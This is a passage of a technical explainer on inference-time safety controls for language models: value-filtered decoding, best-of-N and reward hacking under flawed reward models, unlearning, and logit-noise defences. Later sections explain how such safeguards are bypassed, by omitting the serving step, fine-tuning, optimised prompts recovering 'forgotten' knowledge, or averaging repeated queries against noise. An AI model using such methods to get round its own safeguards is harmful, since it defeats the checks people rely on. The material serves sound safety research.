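Value-filtered decoding, which Einbinder and colleagues introduced in May 2026, is the hard version. The operator sets a threshold c, and the adjusted probability of a token is

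q/Z if V ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

where q is its base probability and Z is the combined base probability of all tokens that pass. In effect, the value function chooses a mask at every step. Einbinder and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change, in KL divergence, that leaves no possible token with a value below c. The tilt only brings the average value up to a target.

The table compares the two for a step with three candidate tokens.

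| Token | Value | Base model | Tilt, λ = 2 | Tilt, λ = 10 | Filter, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.600 | 0.691 | 0.845 | 0.667 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.300 | 0.283 | 0.155 | 0.333 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.026 | 0.00008 | 0 |

A strong tilt nearly eliminates the risky third token, but it also makes the first token more than five times as likely as the second, even though both usually lead to safe answers. The filter keeps their ratio at 2 to 1. It would have changed nothing if all three tokens had passed, whereas the tilt changes the probabilities at every step where the values differ.

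Raising c removes the lowest-value tokens that remain, so the expected value at a step never falls. But the effect isn't smooth, since moving c from 0.84 to 0.86 removes the second token and a third of the probability with it.

In practice, the software samples tokens from the base model instead of evaluating the whole vocabulary. It draws up to 40 and keeps the first whose estimated value is at least c. If all 40 fail, it keeps the one with the highest estimated value. The estimates come from a small network that reads the base model's internal activations, so the method needs access to more than the logits. Einbinder and colleagues trained this network on 5,000 prompts for each dataset, with 16 or 24 labelled answers per prompt.

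### What the filter guarantees when the values are exact

With exact values, filtering never makes the model less safe. The value at any point is the average of the values after the next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. If the current value is at least c, every token the filter removes has a below-average value, so removing them cannot lower the average. If the current value is below c, which can happen only before the first token, every token that survives raises the value. Working backwards from the last token extends this to the whole answer.

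Once the filter has accepted a token, the chance of a safe ending never drops below c. The token's value, which is the chance of a safe ending if the base model continues alone, is at least c, and continuing with the filter is at least as safe. Exact values also guarantee that the filter can always accept another token after the first one, because the current value is the average of the possible next values, and at least one of them must be as high as the average.

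An exact filter would never produce an unsafe answer, which is a stronger guarantee than the floor of c. A finished answer has an exact value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, so any threshold above zero blocks the token that would complete an unsafe answer. Unsafe answers in a real system come from errors in the estimated values or from the limit on the number of candidates.

The other theorem limits how often the filter disturbs answers that would have been safe without it. Einbinder and colleagues prove it with a result on random processes called Ville's inequality, but simple counting gives the same bound. Suppose the base model writes 1,000 answers, of which 900 are safe, and c is 0.5. Of the answers whose value falls below 0.5 at some point, fewer than half will end safely on average, so this group contains fewer safe answers than unsafe ones. Only 100 answers are unsafe, so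 the filter disturbs at most 100 of the 900 safe answers, or 11%.

With c = 0.2, the group contains fewer than one safe answer for every four unsafe ones, so the filter disturbs at most 25 safe answers, or 2.8%. For any threshold and any share p of safe answers, the limit is

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

The published formula averages over prompts, but the average reduces to this overall ratio, so the result doesn't depend on whether some prompts are riskier than others. The limit grows quickly with the threshold c. For p = 0.9, it rises from 44% at c = 0.8 to 100% at c = 0.9.

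### What survives when the values are estimates

The safety guarantee no longer holds when a network estimates the token values. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and lead to a safe answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, but the network estimates these values as 0.4 and 0.7. A filter with threshold c = 0.5 removes the better token and lowers the chance of a safe answer from 0.75 to 0.6.

On three of the six sample prompts that Einbinder and colleagues published, the filter turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. When a user asked about making Molotov cocktails, the base model declined and suggested legal alternatives, but the filtered model began to describe a Molotov cocktail. The researchers chose the samples to illustrate successes and failures, so the samples can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

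Conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets a threshold from examples, can restore the limit on unnecessary interventions. The operator collects safe answers from the base model and records the lowest estimated value each one reaches. A threshold disturbs every answer whose lowest value is below it and no others, so the number disturbed never falls as the threshold rises. The operator picks the highest threshold that disturbs no more than a permitted number.

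For one dataset, about 860 of the 1,000 held-out answers were safe. To keep the rate of unnecessary interventions below α = 5%, the threshold may trigger interventions on at most 42 of them. The method counts the next answer as if it also triggered one, which makes 43 out of 861, just under 5%. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of held-out examples, and it requires future prompts to resemble those in the set.

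The guarantee holds however bad the value network is, so it does little to ensure safety. A network that assigned values at random would pass the same calibration. The filter would disturb about 5% of safe answers and about 5% of unsafe ones, and the model would be no safer than before.

In control engineering, a related method does give a guarantee about safety. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts a filter while the system runs so that, in the long run, its lower bound on the next safety value is correct at a chosen share of steps. The adjustment relies on comparing predictions with what happens next. For text, the true label is available only after the answer is complete, and someone has to supply it.

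Even a small error in the values can change the tilt's distribution, by up to the tanh limit derived earlier. The filter's distribution changes only if an error moves a value across the threshold. In the table with three tokens, no value is within 0.1 of c = 0.5, so errors of up to 0.1 don't affect the filter, but in the worst case they move the tilt's distribution by 0.42 when λ = 10. The filter loses this advantage if values cluster around the threshold. With two equally likely tokens at 0.55 and 0.45, an error of 0.1 on each can switch which token the filter keeps, a total variation distance of 1.

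The fallback is another gap, because it outputs a token that the filter has just rejected. This can happen even when acceptable tokens exist. If the base model assigns a probability of 0.99 to a token that fails the filter, all 40 draws return that token 67% of the time.

### How well it works

Einbinder and colleagues tested the methods on prompts from three public datasets, many of them requests for something harmful. The table gives the share of answers judged harmless. The standard error for the two methods is about 2 to 3 percentage points.

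| Dataset | Base model | Controlled decoding | Value-filtered decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

The filter made the model safer on all three datasets. Its lead over controlled decoding is less certain, because the settings favour the filter. Controlled decoding ran its tilt at λ = 0.2, the weakest of the five strengths tested. The filter ran at α = 0.45, 0.85 and 0.65 on the three datasets, so it was allowed to disturb between 45% and 85% of safe answers. The researchers chose these settings to give the two methods similar estimated thresholds, but the large lead on PKU-SafeRLHF comes from α = 0.85, which they advise against using.

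They then added random noise to the estimated values, with a standard deviation of up to twice the natural variation of the estimates within an answer. The filter stayed ahead in 14 of 15 comparisons, counting those without noise. Between no noise and the most noise, its harmlessness rose from 93.5% to 94.5% on HH-RLHF and fell from 93.5% to 87.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The comparison doesn't show how noise affects a strong tilt, since at λ = 0.2 even an error of 0.5 in the values can move the distribution by at most 0.05. It also doesn't count unnecessary interventions, which noise should make more frequent at a fixed threshold, because a single low estimate is enough to make the filter interfere with a safe answer.

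The results on HH-RLHF at different settings show what the extra safety costs.

| α | Harmless | Helpful | Answers left unchanged | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 9.5% |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 68.0% |

At α = 0.05, the only setting here with a strict limit on unnecessary interventions, the filtered model was no safer than the base model, which gave safe answers 84% of the time. The filter changed 16.8% of all answers, and since it may change only about 5% of the safe ones, most of the answers it changed must have been unsafe. By this estimate, it changed roughly three quarters of the unsafe answers without raising the overall share of safe answers. This is probably because, at a low threshold, the filter only replaces tokens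 that almost guarantee an unsafe answer with tokens that still make one likely.

At α = 0.45, the share of harmless answers is 9.5 percentage points higher than for the base model, but the filter also changes up to 45% of the answers that were already safe, or about 38 in every 100 answers overall. Many of the changed answers may be just as good. The other steering methods in the study changed every answer.

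The drop in helpfulness is hard to interpret because the judge was instructed to rate compliance with a harmful request as helpful and a refusal as unhelpful, so a working filter should lower this score on harmful prompts. Speed fell from 69 tokens per second at α = 0.05 to 45 at α = 0.85 because the software had to draw more candidates.

All the safety figures depend on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which labelled the answers used to train the value network and also judged the final results. If it mislabels a certain kind of harmful answer as safe, the network learns to let that kind through, and the evaluation counts it as a success. The researchers checked 280 of its labels by hand and agreed with 91.4%. The 8.6% they disagreed with is larger than the 6.5% of filtered answers on HH-RLHF that the model labelled unsafe, so the true rate of unsafe answers could be well above or below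 6.5%.

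## What happens when the control is turned up too far?

A filter trained on a judge's labels inherits the judge's mistakes, as the errors in safety values showed. Any control guided by a score has this weakness, and raising the strength makes it worse. The score is a proxy reward, a computable number that stands in for the quality people want. It usually comes from a reward model, a network that learns from examples which of two answers people prefer. A weak control mostly screens out answers with low scores, while a strong one returns only those with the highest scores, including the ones the reward model overrates most. Researchers call it reward hacking when the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

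### Keeping the best of N answers

The simplest control of this kind is best-of-N. The software draws N complete answers from the base model, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. N is the control strength, and N = 1 is the same as sampling from the base model. The method does not need access to the logits, so even customers who cannot set a temperature can use it.

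Only the order of the scores affects the choice. We can therefore describe an answer by its percentile u, the share of the base model's answers that score lower, which is uniform between 0 and 1 if no two answers tie. All N draws fall below u with probability uᴺ, so best-of-N multiplies an answer's base probability by

N · uᴺ⁻¹

At N = 10, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.9 times as likely, and a median answer about 50 times less likely.

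Since uᴺ⁻¹ equals exp((N − 1) log u), best-of-N is an exponential tilt over whole answers, with log u as the score and N − 1 as the strength. Its KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of the multiplier. For the highest of N draws, log u averages −1/N, which gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The divergence is 0.19 at N = 2, 1.40 at N = 10 and 5.91 at N = 1,000. It may be smaller if answers can tie, and it is zero for a model that always gives the same answer.

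The earlier covariance formula for tilts now gives the effect on true quality r, if we treat N as continuous:

dE[r]/dN = Cov(r, log u)

The standard deviation of log u is 1/N, and that of r is at most half its range. If quality runs from 0 to 1, it therefore changes by at most 1/(2N) per unit of N, so the control is smooth and each extra answer matters less than the one before. Quality need not be monotone in N, because the one-step variance identity, applied here to whole answers, guarantees only that the average of log u rises.

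### A reward model that is wrong at the top

Suppose the proxy reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. True quality equals the proxy reward up to 0.9 and is zero above that, so the reward model is right about nine answers in ten and completely wrong about those it scores highest. If we draw N independent answers and keep the one with the highest proxy reward, its expected true quality is N/(N + 1) × 0.9ᴺ⁺¹.

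| N | Expected proxy | Expected quality | Chance of returning an overrated answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.405 | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.486 | 19% | 0.193 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.492 | 27% | 0.432 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.472 | 34% | 0.636 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.285 | 65% | 1.403 |

Quality peaks at N = 3, and from N = 7 onwards the selected answers are worse on average than the base model's. An operator who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement. SWAI's accuracy on reading level also peaked at a middle strength, δ = 1.5.

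Real reward models can produce the same pattern. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three language models each generate 512 answers to each of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set. They selected among the answers with OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion weights. As N increased, the average score of the selected answer kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell.

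### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N also draws N answers but chooses among them at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0 it behaves like the base model, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. As N grows with λ fixed, its output distribution approaches the base model's distribution over whole answers, exponentially tilted by the proxy reward. The method doesn't need to compute the sum over continuations that token-by-token tilting requires.

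Liu, Wan and Gündüz (2026), in *ExpBoN*, give an example with three possible answers, whose base probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and whose scores are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The exact tilt at λ = 2 changes the probabilities to 0.591, 0.212 and 0.197. With ten draws, the KL divergence between this target and soft best-of-N is 0.006. It is 0.0004 for their own variant, which adds an exponentially distributed random number to each λ · score and keeps the answer with the highest total. They prove that the variant's expected proxy reward never falls as N grows, but warn that reaching the target faster doesn't help, and may do harm, if the proxy is wrong.

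*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes another variant, best-of-Poisson, in which the number of answers is one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. The exponential tilt has the smallest possible KL divergence for a given expected proxy reward, and best-of-Poisson's is within 0.007 of it.

A smaller divergence doesn't guarantee better answers, though. In the example above, best-of-3 and a tilt with λ of about 3.6 both have an expected proxy of 0.75. The tilt has a smaller divergence (0.41 compared with 0.43), but its expected quality is lower (0.454 compared with 0.492) and it returns an overrated answer more often (31% of the time instead of 27%).

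### How often can quality turn?

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as the control strength increases, the expected proxy reward keeps rising, while expected true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

The theorem has three conditions. First, for any two answers, raising the strength must always increase the odds of the higher-scoring one relative to the other. Second, the rate at which an answer's log-probability changes with the strength must increase continuously with its score. For best-of-N this rate is 1/N + log u, so the condition holds. Third, true quality must be bounded. Best-of-Poisson and the exponential tilt also meet the conditions, but Khalaf and colleagues note that the guarantee doesn't extend to soft best-of-N.

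This allows four patterns. Quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (reward hacking), or fall and then rise, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking. As an example of reward grokking, suppose quality is 1 for answers with proxy scores in the bottom half or top tenth, and 0 for the rest. Expected quality is 0.60 at N = 1, 0.40 at N = 3 and 0.65 at N = 10, so an operator who stopped raising N when quality first fell would miss the later improvement. They title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it doesn't imply that quality must eventually fall.

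The theorem is false as stated. Suppose quality is 1 for percentiles from 0.3 to 0.5 and from 0.9 to 0.95, and 0 elsewhere. Expected quality under best-of-N is then as follows.

| N | 1 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.212 | 0.259 | 0.237 |

The curve turns three times. The proof uses a lemma that limits how often the average of a fixed function can change sign, but the function in the proof changes with N.

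For best-of-N, the conclusion does hold if true quality has only one peak or one valley along the proxy scale. Quality then crosses any given level at most twice between the lowest and highest scores. As N grows, expected quality also crosses that level at most twice, and two crossings must come in the same order, such as up and then down for a peak. The curve of expected quality can therefore change direction at most once. In the example with the overrated top tenth, true quality has a single peak, so expected quality can't recover at a larger N once it has started to fall.

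Khalaf and colleagues also give a rule for predicting the pattern from the slope of quality at the two ends of the proxy scale. The rule fails when quality is flat at one end. In the example with the overrated top tenth, it would wrongly predict steady improvement. In their own illustration, where quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), it would predict an immediate decline, but expected quality rises from 19% of the maximum at N = 1 to 68% at N = 12. Whether the first increases in N help depends on the covariance over the whole range of answers, not just on the slopes at the ends.

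### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, the procedure Khalaf and colleagues build on the theorem, looks for the strength at which quality stops improving. The operator collects answers that have both a proxy score and a true score, and converts the proxy scores to percentiles. The software then solves for the strength at which the derivative of expected quality is zero. For best-of-N, the covariance above is zero at this strength, and the software rounds N to a whole number. In the example with the overrated top tenth, the solution is N = 2.62, which rounds to 3.

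The true scores used for calibration take a lot of compute to obtain. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model too compute-intensive to run on every request. The operator needs them only once, but the calibration can be no better than the model that produces them.

The derivative is also zero at a minimum, and a curve with several turns has several points where it is zero. An operator can avoid both problems by using the same data to estimate expected quality at every N from 1 to 1,000 and picking the N with the highest estimate. This takes very little computation.

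In the first experiment, the researchers generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the truth. They then built a faulty proxy by reversing the scores of the best 5% to 20% of summaries. They measured quality as the chance that the selected summary's true score was at least 10% above a random summary's. This chance rose and then fell as N increased, and HedgeTune found the peaks. Even with only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. Because the researchers designed the fault, the experiment confirms the calculation but doesn't show how common such faults are.

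The second experiment used faults that arose in training. The researchers trained small reward models, with 44 million weights each, on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, in some runs with 25% label noise. They then used the small models to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs quality rose and then fell, and a suitable N or λ avoided the decline. In others the small model disagreed with the larger one throughout, and the best setting was λ = 0, which leaves the base model unchanged. Both experiments used a reward model as the standard of quality, so neither measures how satisfied people would be.

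### Is best-of-N the wrong method?

HedgeTune keeps best-of-N and looks for a safe setting. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-N, even with the best choice of N, can fall well short of what another method could achieve.

The only assumption is that the reward model's squared error, averaged over the base model's answers, is ε², so the errors could be concentrated anywhere. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely, so its average squared error is at most Nε², and its average error at most √N · ε. A larger N therefore increases the possible damage from errors, while a smaller N may miss good answers. With the best choice of N, the worst-case loss compared with a better model is proportional to ε^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. The best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. If the reward model's error fell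 by a factor of 1,000, the worst-case loss would fall by a factor of about 100 for best-of-N and 1,000 for the best method.

Their alternative multiplies each answer's base probability by

max(0, (score − c)/β)

where β is a setting and c is a cut-off that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The software estimates c from N answers and then accepts or rejects answers at random to match the formula. With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, no answer becomes more than 11 times as likely, however large N is. An exponential tilt with λ = 1/β = 10 can favour the top answer over the bottom one by a factor of 22,026.

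A larger N now only brings the output closer to this formula, and β sets the strength of the control. For any fixed β, Huang and colleagues prove a limit on the loss that holds for every sufficiently large N, so performance can still decline as N grows, but only to that limit. In the example with the overrated top tenth, β = 0.5 gives exactly the distribution of best-of-2 and a quality of 0.486, while β = 0.02 gives a quality of 0.217. The ideal β depends on ε and on how often the base model already gives good answers, and an operator usually knows neither.

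In their experiments, each method could use up to 8,192 answers per question. When Phi-3-Mini answered GSM8K questions and OASST, the smallest of four reward models, scored the answers, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the alternative raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the alternative by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers chose the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192, so these results don't show that the alternative beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

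In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) object to the squared error that Huang and colleagues, including Block, use to measure a reward model's mistakes. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-N picks. Reward models are also usually trained on comparisons, so their scores may have no meaningful scale. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the reward model ranks two of the base model's answers wrongly. They judge the selected answer by its win rate, the chance that it is truly better than one from the base model, with a tie counting as half.

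Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is provably optimal by these measures, up to a logarithmic factor, but too large an N still does harm. In the example with the overrated top tenth, the win rate rises from 50% at N = 1 to 58% at N = 3, then falls to 35% at N = 10.

Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that picks at random from the top N/M answers. Their upper bound on its loss has one term that shrinks as 1/N and others that depend only on M, so drawing more answers never weakens the guarantee. In the same example with M = 2, expected quality is 0.486 at N = 2 and 0.512 at N = 4, and it approaches 0.56 as N grows, which is higher than best-of-N achieves at any N. With M = 10, however, the variant would eventually select only overrated answers, which have a quality of zero. They accept that M needs tuning and expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice when a decline at large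 N is not a concern.

The two results don't contradict each other, because they bound different kinds of loss. A win rate counts a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one equally, as one lost comparison each. Sriraman and Block show that a reward model can rank nearly all pairs correctly and still cause a large loss in expected quality. A good win rate is therefore little reassurance to an operator worried about rare, very bad answers. If answers are simply right or wrong, win rate and expected quality largely agree, and both papers find best-of-N close to optimal with a well-chosen N. Huang and colleagues' main benchmarks all score answers as right or wrong, so they don't test the cases where the theory predicts the largest advantage for their method.

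### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Both alternatives limit how much more likely any answer can become, whether or not the reward model is wrong about it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the activations of one layer of the reward model. The prediction error should be small for familiar answers and larger for unusual ones. Their method, caution, subtracts a multiple λ of this error from each answer's score and then selects the answer with the highest result as usual.

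They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OASST, after training the small network only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
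| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution raises peak accuracy and removes most of the decline. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy with caution as rising steadily with N, but in their table it falls 1.5 points from its peak. The 15.5% improvement they report over the reward model is relative, and it compares caution at its best N with the reward model at N = 512. With both at N = 512, the gap is 9.6 percentage points.

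On the other two benchmarks, the penalty did better without the reward model, so the reward model's scores were making the choice worse. Familiarity may be a useful guide partly because it favours answers in the required format. In one published case, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong answer that ignored the format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short correct answer rose from 976th to first.

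Only λ is left to tune. On GSM8K with N = 512, accuracy was 72.5% when the penalty's share of the combined score was 0.2 and 81.0% when it was 0.8. The best share will depend on how reliable the reward model is for the task. Yu and colleagues' proof that caution improves on best-of-N covers only a simplified setting where true quality is a linear function of an answer's features, so the decline on real tasks could return at larger N.

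### Choosing N from a few true scores

Tuning β, M or λ requires some measure of true quality, just as tuning N does. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several reward models and adjusts the base model's temperature, but it too must calibrate each reward model's weight to limit reward hacking.

Schweisthal and colleagues reduce the amount of data needed to choose N. HedgeTune uses a true score for every answer in its calibration set. Their method needs only one answer per prompt with a known result, such as a user rating. It draws more answers to the same prompt, which need no true scores, to estimate the rated answer's percentile u. It then weights the rating by N · uᴺ⁻¹, the factor by which best-of-N would change that answer's probability. Averaging the weighted ratings over prompts estimates the quality at any N. A further correction uses predicted ratings to reduce noise,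 and the estimate stays right on average even if the predictions are poor.

The cautious version of the rule calculates a lower confidence limit on the improvement over the base model for each N. It picks the N with the highest limit, or N = 1 if no limit is above zero. Given enough data, the chosen N is at least as good as the base model with a probability the operator sets, such as 95%.

The estimates are least precise at large N. In a simulation with 4,096 rated answers and quality between 0 and 1, the 95% confidence interval was 0.05 wide at N = 8 and 0.46 wide at N = 256. The interval is wide at N = 256 because best-of-256 usually picks an answer from about the top 1%, and only about 40 of the 4,096 rated answers are in that range. The guarantee covers only the average over prompts, so an N that passes can still make the answers to some kinds of question worse.

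## How are these controls undone, and can an outsider tell they are there?

Best-of-N, like every other control described so far, is a step in the serving software. The weights stay the same, so anyone who runs them without that step gets the base model back.

This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that anyone who has such a model can trivially disable safeguards outside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise lists deleting the code that prevents harmful uses among the ways people misuse open models. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, including changes to the weights. But fine-tuning takes data, computing time and some skill, whereas a user can remove a shift or a mask just by leaving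 it out. A developer who finds a problem after release cannot recall copies already downloaded.

A customer of a hosted model cannot access the step that applies the control, so the control holds as long as the operator keeps it on and the weights do not leak.

### Suppressing an answer or removing the knowledge

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of the field, separate methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that only suppress it, and they put changes to the logits in the second group. One method they describe trains an assistant model to memorise the data that the main model should forget, then subtracts its logits:

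z′ = z_main − α · z_assistant

Suppose the main model, when completing a private fact, gives the true answer a logit of 5 and the only alternative a logit of 2, so the true answer has a probability of 95%. If the assistant's logits are 4 and 0, subtracting them with α = 1 leaves logits of 1 and 2, and the probability falls to 27%. On unrelated text the assistant's logits should be nearly equal, so subtracting them barely changes the probabilities. The main model still contains the fact, however, and setting α to 0 restores the 95% probability.

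The system now also stores the fact in the assistant. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, raise the same difficulty with output filters, because a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman must recognise Spiderman.

In this example, a test that used only greedy selection would overestimate the suppression. It would never return the private fact, because the alternative has the higher logit, but someone who sampled ten answers would have a 96% chance of seeing the fact at least once.

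Changing the weights does not guarantee that the knowledge is removed either. The usual approach, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training so that the model gets worse at the data it should forget. In experiments that Ren and colleagues review, models treated this way still answered part of the original question correctly, and in one study, specially optimised prompts recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. Further training on related but harmless text also brought knowledge back. Ren and colleagues conclude that such a model mostly learns to recognise the topic and behave as if it knew nothing about it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also classes most gradient-based methods as suppression, which works against people who can only send ordinary prompts. Making a model forget in a way that also works against someone with the weights remains an open problem.

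Logit controls are therefore easier to undo than most alternatives, but some other controls also leave the knowledge in the model. Whether that matters depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues think suppressing material can be enough for a commercial service if the model does not reproduce it under expected use. According to Bogen and colleagues, suppression would probably not comply with a law that requires a company to remove someone's training data. They add that removal does not ensure suppression. A model retrained without a particular phone number, for example, may still produce that number because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

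Xu, Du and colleagues say in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) that the measured effect of one such inference-time method depends on the configuration in which researchers tested it. An operator who moves a model to new serving software should therefore repeat the tests, even if the weights are identical.

### Does noise survive copying?

A copier without the weights can still train a new model on the service's answers. In *Caliber*, Wang and colleagues tested how much of the damage from logit noise carries over to the copy. As the service, they used a ResNet-110 classifier trained on half of the CIFAR-100 training images. The copier had no true labels for the other 25,000 images, but sent them to the service and received noisy scores. They set the noise so that the service kept 95%, 85% or 75% of its original accuracy, using the calibration described earlier, and trained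 three networks from scratch on the scores.

| Network | No noise | 95% kept | 85% kept | 75% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service itself | 64.0% | 60.7% | 54.3% | 47.2% |
| Copy, ResNet-56 | 59.7% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 49.3% |
| Copy, ResNet-110 | 61.0% | 59.5% | 55.1% | 50.2% |
| Copy, VGG-16 | 60.1% | 60.2% | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The mildest noise barely affects the copies' accuracy, and the strongest lowers it by 8.6 to 10.8 percentage points. But under the strongest noise, every copy is more accurate than the service it learned from. The service lost 16.8 points and the copies lost about 10 on average, so training the copies averaged out roughly 40% of the loss. An honest customer flagged by mistake would lose more accuracy than a copier would.

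The results for language models are harder to interpret because the copies already knew much of the material. Three Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights learned from a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's scores on 12,042 multiple-choice questions. Without noise, their accuracy rose by 7.0, 3.1 and 3.6 points. With noise at the 75% setting, the changes were +2.3, −0.4 and −1.3 points. On a test of 2,000 questions, the last two changes are close to zero, so the two larger models gained nothing from copying the noisy scores.

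Someone copying the network can get a more accurate copy by sending the same image several times and averaging the scores. The accuracies below are from a separate run at the 75% setting, where a copy made without noise reached 60.5%.

| Requests per image | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the copy | 50.0% | 54.3% | 56.9% | 59.2% | 60.4% |

Sending each image 16 times undoes the defence almost completely, but it also raises the number of requests from 25,000 to 400,000, which a provider is more likely to notice. The provider can stop exact repeats from helping by computing the noise from the input, so that the same image always gets the same noise. With this change, 16 requests per image left the copy at 50.3%. A slightly different image still gets different noise, so a copier can average over similar inputs with more effort.

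Returning only labels does not prevent averaging either. When noise lowered label accuracy to about 47%, a copy trained on one label per image reached 44.9%. Using the most common label from 64 requests per image raised the copy's accuracy to 56.0%, compared with 60.5% without noise.

### A bound for one input

Wang and colleagues also show how many requests it takes to recover the original logits for a single input. If each request returns the true logits plus fresh noise of variance σ², the average of M replies has an error of variance σ²/M per logit. They prove that no other way of combining the replies has a smaller worst-case error.

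The proof pretends that the true logits are themselves random, with mean zero and variance ρ². The best possible estimate then has an average squared error of

ρ²σ² / (Mρ² + σ²)

per logit. A method's worst case is at least as bad as its average, and this average approaches σ²/M as ρ grows, so the worst case cannot be below σ²/M. In terms of the noise intensity v, which is σ² divided by the squared median margin, reducing v from 0.8 to 0.05 takes at least 16 requests for that input.

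The same formula suggests why the bound does not cover copying as a whole. If the copier knows roughly where the logits lie, so that ρ equals σ, a single reply gives an error of σ²/2 instead of σ². A network learns roughly where they lie from other inputs during training. The copier's 25,000 images include about 250 from each class, and the noise on one photograph partly cancels the noise on similar photographs. The copies could therefore outperform the service with only one request per image. Wang and colleagues leave open how many requests copying a whole model requires.

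Returned scores can also reveal facts about the model itself. Researchers have used a production language model's replies to recover its final layer, which produces the logits. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra no longer returns log-probabilities, which may be for this reason or for others.

### The same outputs from different causes

Customers may want to know whether an operator is adjusting the model they use. Camargo argued in August 2026 that they cannot tell from the outputs alone. A suitable shift can turn a model's distribution into any other with the same possible outputs, so any observed preference could come from the weights alone or from neutral weights plus a shift.

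Suppose an assistant recommends product A over product B 55% of the time. Training could have produced that preference, or someone could have added 0.2 to A's logit at the point where a model with no preference names a product. An outsider would need about 780 answers to distinguish 55% from an even split, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate and a 20% false-negative rate. But they couldn't determine the cause from the answers, however many they collected. Camargo calls undisclosed commercial steering of this kind "probability placement" and presents it as technically possible, but gives no evidence that any large provider does it.

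A customer who sees only text could not easily tell whether the owner was degrading the model by adding noise to its logits or had just chosen a high temperature, although these are two of the basic operations. Suppose a service samples between two outputs whose logits differ by 2. With fresh noise of σ = 1 on each logit, it picks the higher one 81.6% of the time. With no noise and a temperature of 1.336, it does so 81.7% of the time. If the logits differ by 1, the figures are 67.5% and 67.9%, and it would take more than 100,000 answers to tell them apart.

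A customer could distinguish fresh noise from a fixed temperature by repeating a request and comparing the log-probabilities, provided the service returns them after the adjustment. Fresh noise changes them each time, while a fixed temperature leaves them nearly constant. This check would not detect noise computed from the input, since that noise is the same each time the request is repeated.

A reference run, in which the auditor runs the same weights without any adjustment, helps more. Camargo's argument allows a different shift for every possible beginning of a text, but real adjustments are usually simpler. A constant bias on a token, for example, multiplies its odds by the same factor in every sentence, which retraining is very unlikely to do. An auditor who found this pattern would have good evidence of a logit bias, although a determined operator could avoid producing the pattern.

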